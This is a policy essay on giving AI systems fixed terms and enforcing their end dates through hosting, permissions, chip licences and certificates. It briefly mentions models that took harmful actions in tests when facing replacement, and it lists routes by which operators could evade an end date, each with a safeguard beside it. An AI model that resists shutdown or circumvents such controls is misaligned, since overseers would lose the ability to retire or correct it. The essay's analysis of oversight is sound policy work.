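If the reason for replacing a system is that its rules have gone out of date, the most fitting term is one that ends when the world changes. A new benefits law or a much better AI might count as such a change, but opponents of the agency will be tempted to declare one too early. The safest combination is a charter that ends after ten years in any case, with an earlier review if there is a large rise in the number of decisions or an independent panel's finding triggers one. The agency will probably use several successive models in ten years, so the charter also allows legislators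 to judge rules and habits that pass from one model to the next.

Legislators must also decide whether the agency can be renewed forever. They can probably see most of its faults by comparing it with caseworkers and a rival system, so I would not force them to replace a good agency. The case for a nonrenewable term is stronger where nobody can check the AI's work against anything else, as with a system that advises a government on secret intelligence.

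An AI-run firm needs a fixed-term charter less than a public agency does, because its customers can leave and its creditors can close it. An end date makes more sense if customers have no alternative, as with a water company. When the charter expired, a regulator would decide whether to renew the firm's right to supply water. If the regulator refused, the pipes and customer records would pass to the next company.

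## How an end date could be enforced on an AI system

The end date of a president's term takes effect because other people act on it. Officials stop taking the former president's orders, and banks stop honouring the former president's signature. An AI system with an expired charter will keep answering requests until someone takes away something it needs, such as its computers, passwords or legal standing. The table lists the main places where someone could do that.

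| Where the end date applies | Who holds the switch | What the switch cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | The company that runs the model on its servers | Copies of the weights that other people hold |
| Permissions | Whoever grants passwords, budgets and access | What the agent has already done, and access it gets elsewhere |
| Chips | Whoever issues the chips' licences | Older chips, and models small enough for ordinary computers |
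| Legal certificates | The body that assesses the system | Systems that the law lets their makers assess |
| Registries | The registrar, and everyone who checks the register | Dealings with people who do not check |
| Charters of AI-run firms | The authority that grants charters, and the courts | The AIs, which another firm could use |

### Website certificates

Web browsers already enforce end dates on website owners. When a browser opens a secure website, the site sends it a certificate, a file in which an independent issuer confirms that whoever runs the site controls its address. The file contains an end date and the issuer's digital signature, so the owner cannot change the date without invalidating the signature. After that date, browsers show a warning instead of the site.

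Certificate issuers and browser makers set the maximum lifetime of certificates together in a voluntary body, the CA/Browser Forum. Its first rules allowed certificates to last 60 months, and later cuts lowered the limit to 398 days. The Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) reduced it further, to 200 days from 15 March 2026, 100 days from 15 March 2027 and 47 days from 15 March 2029 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*). Of the 30 issuers that voted, 25 were in favour and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes. Some suppliers are moving faster than the schedule. UW–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* (2025) warns staff that their certificates will last only 90 days from 31 December 2026.

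Issuers can also revoke a bad certificate early, which is removal for fault, but the ballot explains why this is not enough. Someone has to notice the problem, and issuers do not always revoke certificates within the required time even when they know which ones are affected. A browser then has to check with another computer that each certificate is still good, which slows pages down and sometimes fails. To enforce an end date, a browser only has to compare the date with the clock, which the CA/Browser Forum calls "incredibly reliable".

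Suppose a thief copies a site's secret key at a random moment, nobody notices, and the owner changes the key at each renewal. On average, the thief can then impersonate the site for 199 days if the certificate lasts 398 days, and for about 24 days if it lasts 47.

The people who enforce a website certificate's expiry date lose little by doing so, and a site owner who wants visitors cannot avoid them. Every site faces the same limit, so no owner gains an advantage by ignoring it. A lapse affects only one site, and its owner can usually fix it quickly by getting a new certificate. Legislators deciding whether to let a benefits agency expire face a much harder choice, because the people who depend on it would suffer.

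### What automatic renewal does to scrutiny

An organisation with 1,000 certificates has to renew about 920 a year if they last 398 days and about 7,800 if they last 47. At half an hour each, the work would grow from 460 hours a year to 3,900, or about two full-time jobs. Organisations will therefore have to automate renewal, a change that the ballot's supporters expected and welcomed.

The software that renews a website's security certificate has to prove periodically that the owner controls the site's address. Certificate issuers could previously reuse such a proof for 398 days, but by 2029 they will be able to reuse it for only 10. Frequent renewal therefore catches sites whose address has changed hands and sites that nobody maintains. But renewal doesn't check whether a site is honest, so a fraudster can renew as easily as an honest owner. Utah's renewal process has a similar weakness,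 because the state renews all its regulations on schedule each year in one bill and examines almost none of them.

Automatic renewal could do the same limited job for AI agents. Software could renew an agent only after confirming that it still has an identifiable owner, that its weights and instructions match the approved ones, and that it passes a fixed set of tests. This would shut down forgotten agents, but it would not catch a fault that the tests miss, however often they run.

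A short automatic term therefore works best inside a longer one that people review. At the benefits agency with a ten-year charter, the agents' passwords could expire every night and renew automatically every morning, but none would work after the charter's last day in December 2037. Legislators would decide once in ten years whether to renew the charter, and if they refused, the passwords would stop working without further action.

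### Permissions that run out

Engineers call how long a permission lasts its *time-to-live*. An agent whose password has a time-to-live of 24 hours loses access the next day unless a person or program renews it.

Agents can pass work to other agents, so a time limit on one is useless if its helpers can carry on. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, addresses this with a rule about chains of delegation. Let P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ be the unexpired permissions held by each person or agent in the chain, from the first grantor to the last helper. The last helper may do only what lies in

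P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ,

where ∩ means what the sets have in common. A delegated permission can therefore be weaker than its parent but never stronger, and it stops working when its parent does.

Suppose a shop manager lets a refund agent pay out up to $500 until 30 June. The agent lets a helper pay out up to $100 until 31 December. On 1 July the helper's own permission has six months left, but the agent's permission has expired, so the helper can no longer pay out anything.

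Cutting an agent off mid-task can also do harm, such as leaving a customer charged for an order that nobody placed. Tallam's design offers gentler options, such as narrowing the agent's permissions, passing the task to a person or reversing an action already taken. An action goes ahead only if every relevant control system confirms it. In tests of the program that makes the decisions, the delegation rule held in every trial and each decision took less than ten microseconds. Tallam has not yet tested the full design with working agents.

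The design controls what an agent may do but not how its model behaves. It also leaves the operator in control of renewal, so the operator can keep a favourite agent running forever. To enforce a term against the operator's wishes, someone else must issue at least one permission that the agent cannot work without. For the benefits agency, the state treasury could issue the authority to make payments and refuse to renew it after the charter ends.

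### Stopping a hosted model

Customers of the strongest American models use them over the internet and do not have the weights, so the company that runs the servers can cut everyone off at once. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Rep. Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require the biggest developers to maintain this ability. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says no law guarantees that these developers could cut off access in an emergency.

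The government could order a shutdown after a serious incident, such as an AI causing ten deaths or interfering with an instruction to stop. The company would have to preserve the weights, warn users and confirm that it had obeyed, which officials would check through audits or inspections. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would apply in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, about 15 times the average daily revenue of the smallest company covered.

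The bill creates an emergency power and sets no end dates, but a legislature could use the same mechanisms to enforce end dates. The bill also asks officials to consider requiring developers to be able to move work to a backup system or an earlier version. Without a backup, regulators would hesitate to enforce an end date on any model that hospitals or banks relied on.

### The forced withdrawal of two Claude models

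A government has already forced a developer to take models off the public market. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected partners who defend computer systems. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that on 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model.

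Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and disabled both models for everyone that night because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says that less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that all eight other models it tested could produce the report's one demonstration of an attack. These included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which the order did not cover. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests. In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models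 are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and the public regained access the next day.

The episode shows that a government can end public access to a hosted model within hours. However, the models were three days old, so few customers could have come to depend on them. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses had used for two years would do more damage.

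It also shows the problem with removing a system for fault when nobody has agreed on what counts as a fault. The government published neither the order nor its reasons, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Commerce Department had often used private letters like this one to restrict chip exports to China, but never so broadly. S&P Global (2026) reported that a department official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked for the criteria, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026).

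According to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and some observers saw the order as punishment. Others thought the company had brought it on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supported a power to block unsafe models, but only under a transparent process set by law. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order also put pressure on other developers. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request.

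A published end date that applied to every developer would give officials much less room to single out one company. It would not help with a danger discovered three days after release, so governments would still need an emergency power and clear rules for using it.

### Licences for chips

A hardware switch could stop models that no company hosts. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, described "offline licensing", in which an AI chip would work only with a licence that its owner has to renew. If the licence lapsed, the chip would stop, whatever model it was running.

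Disabling a chip through its licence is a poor way to retire one model, because it would also stop everything else the owner runs on that chip. It is better suited as a last resort against an organisation that ignores the end of its charter. Licensing would not affect chips already sold without the feature. It would also give a lot of power to the office issuing the licences, which could switch off the licensed chips of any customer in the world.

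The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location, but would not make them stop working on a set date. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, argued in August 2025 against building in any kill switch, because attackers might learn to use it.

### Legal certificates, registries and charters

Under Article 44 of the European Union's AI Act, certificates last at most five years for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and four years for other high-risk uses such as recruitment. They are issued by notified bodies, which are independent assessors designated by governments. The assessor can extend a certificate any number of times, but must reassess the system each time. It can also suspend or withdraw a certificate early if the system stops meeting the requirements, but it must give reasons and the maker can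 appeal.

The four-year certificate term applies to few systems. Under Article 43, the makers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products assess their own systems, and a self-assessment does not expire. A system that decides benefit claims would be in this group, so the benefits agency would have no certificate that could expire. Four years is also longer than any public model discussed earlier has lasted, although a certificate covers the whole system, which may use several models in turn.

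Nobody yet knows how well these terms will work. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. A four-year certificate issued on the earlier date would expire in December 2031. The amendments also let an assessor apply once to work under both the AI Act and other product laws, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. This may help ensure there are enough assessors when many certificates come up for renewal together.

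The Act also requires makers to enter most high-risk systems in an EU database before selling them, and public authorities to register their use of them, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The entries include the expiry date of any certificate. But the entries for systems used in policing, migration and border control are not public and leave out the certificate details, so citizens cannot check whether such a system's certificate has expired.

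A registry works only if people refuse to deal with systems that are not on it. Bovell, in *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, proposes a licence check for agents that spend money or sign contracts. A licensing company would verify the agent's owner, much as a bank verifies a customer before issuing a card, and an airline selling a ticket would have to confirm that the agent's licence was valid. This resembles a browser rejecting a site with an expired certificate, but browser makers lose nothing when they turn away a site, whereas the airline would lose a sale. The airline would probably check carefully only if it had to bear the loss from dealing with an unlicensed agent.

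Bovell's licences end when someone revokes them for misuse. Experience with website certificates suggests adding a short expiry date, so that a licence ends even if nobody notices the misuse.

The same method could enforce the end date in an AI-run firm's charter. In the algorithmic corporations described earlier, an AI's action counts as the company's only if it carries a secure certificate. If each certificate lasted a day and the registrar stopped issuing them when the charter ended, banks and suppliers could refuse the firm's instructions within a day. The charter would also have to name someone to take over the firm's assets and pay its debts. The owner could still register a new company with the same AIs, so a regulator that had given the old firm a scarce right, such as supplying water, should make the new one compete for it.

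### When a change should end an approval

A date is only one possible trigger. Aviation regulators also end an approval when something important changes. Programmers who write aircraft software use other software tools to build and check it, and a standard called DO-330 governs when such a tool needs approval again. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes three cases:

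- *Nothing has changed.* If the tool, its requirements and its surroundings are all the same, the old approval stands.
- *The surroundings have changed.* The old approval stands only if the applicant shows that the new surroundings are equivalent.
- *The tool has changed.* It needs approval again, and the applicant analyses which parts of the old evidence still hold.

The burden of proof is on the applicant, whose approval lapses if they cannot show that a change is harmless. Most AI deployments have the opposite default, in which an operator can update the model or its instructions and carry on until someone shows a problem.

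The third rule is hard to apply to AI. In an ordinary program, an engineer can often trace which functions a changed line affects. But European aviation regulators concluded that for machine learning "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". Further training on a narrow task can also change unrelated behaviour, as in the student models that picked up a preference from lists of numbers. After any change to the weights, a regulator would therefore be wise to require all the tests again, not only those that seem relevant.

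Zietsman proposes applying the aviation approach to the documents that govern an AI, such as its instructions. Each document would state which events end its validity, how long it lasts if none of them happens, and who must start the review. Because the text is fixed, people can check it even when the AI's behaviour is unpredictable. Zietsman found no such requirement in nine regulated sectors. The closest was the US Food and Drug Administration's rule for AI in medical devices, under which manufacturers define in advance which changes they may make and what performance would require a new submission. An expiry date would force someone to look at the instructions again, but it would not make the AI behave well.

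### Models that accept shutdown

Developers can also try to build compliance into the model. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, would require its models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Training a model to stop at its end date would help with one specific danger, since some models have taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement. But the training might not hold in situations the developer did not foresee, and then the system itself would decide whether to stop. A website's certificate, by contrast, expires whether or not the site cooperates. It is safer to treat a model's willingness to stop as an addition to outside switches, which should work even if the training has failed.

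A model's acceptance of its end date also doesn't stop an operator who wants to keep the system running. A perfectly obedient model will keep working past that date if the person in charge tells it to.

### Five ways around an end date

Presidents who outstay their terms usually use one of five methods, and an operator who wants to keep an AI system past its end date could try something similar.

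| Route for a president | Counterpart for an AI system | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | The operator changes the end date | An outside body sets the date, and others check it |
| Adopt a new constitution | A new version restarts the term | The term belongs to the role, not the version |
| Persuade the courts | The reviewers rule that the limit does not apply | Independent reviewers who publish their reasons |
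| Install a controlled successor | A copy or close descendant takes over | Test the successor for the incumbent's errors |
| Delay the election | The operator says that stopping now is too dangerous | A tested backup, and one short extension at most |

Changing the end date is the easiest route to close technically, because a digital signature makes a changed date obvious. But whoever sets the date can still change it lawfully. Burkina Faso's protesters could see an amendment coming and organise against it, whereas a regulator could extend an AI agency's term in a notice that few people read. Any extension should therefore require a public vote at least as visible as the one that set the term.

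The legislature can count the time limit from the date the AI first receives its authority, so that updates don't restart it. A major change could bring the next review forward, as in aviation, but never delay it. Counting from that date is also simpler than deciding whether an updated agent is a new one, a question that may have no good answer.

The reviewing body will probably use AI, and a tool built on the same base model as the incumbent may miss any faults the two share. Reviewers should use tools from other developers and test those tools on deliberately planted faults. A final end date does not depend on the reviewers' judgement, which is its main advantage if the incumbent may have influenced them.

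Published weights make the fourth route very hard to close. Anyone can download an "open-weight" model and run it, and no authority can recall the copies. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic’s Mythos but major questions remain* notes that American export controls have so far left such models alone, partly because nobody could contain them after publication. Kahn reports a security researcher's point that attempts to restrict strong encryption software in the 1990s generally failed too. An end date can still apply to what the model is allowed to do. A court can stop accepting documents from a retired system, and a bank can refuse its payments, even if thousands of copies still exist. These measures protect people in their dealings with institutions, but they don't stop someone from running the model privately to cause harm. Because publishing the weights can't be undone,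 the decision needs scrutiny beforehand.

Competition gives companies a reason to delay replacing their AI systems. Suppose two lenders each use an AI to approve loans, and replacing it costs $4 million every four years. A hidden fault would cost borrowers $20 million and the lenders nothing. A lender that replaces its system on schedule is $1 million a year worse off than a rival that does not, so neither will do it voluntarily. Requiring both to replace their systems would remove this disadvantage. Browser makers solved the same problem for websites by applying one limit to all of them. The EU can do much the same for AI systems sold in its market, since its AI Act also covers foreign suppliers.

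An end date is harder to enforce when the rival is another country's army or intelligence agency, because no customer or bank could refuse an expired system. Each government would have to trust that the other had retired its system, because a copy of the weights is easy to hide. A government could still set end dates for its own military systems, but its generals would have a strong argument for an extension each time.
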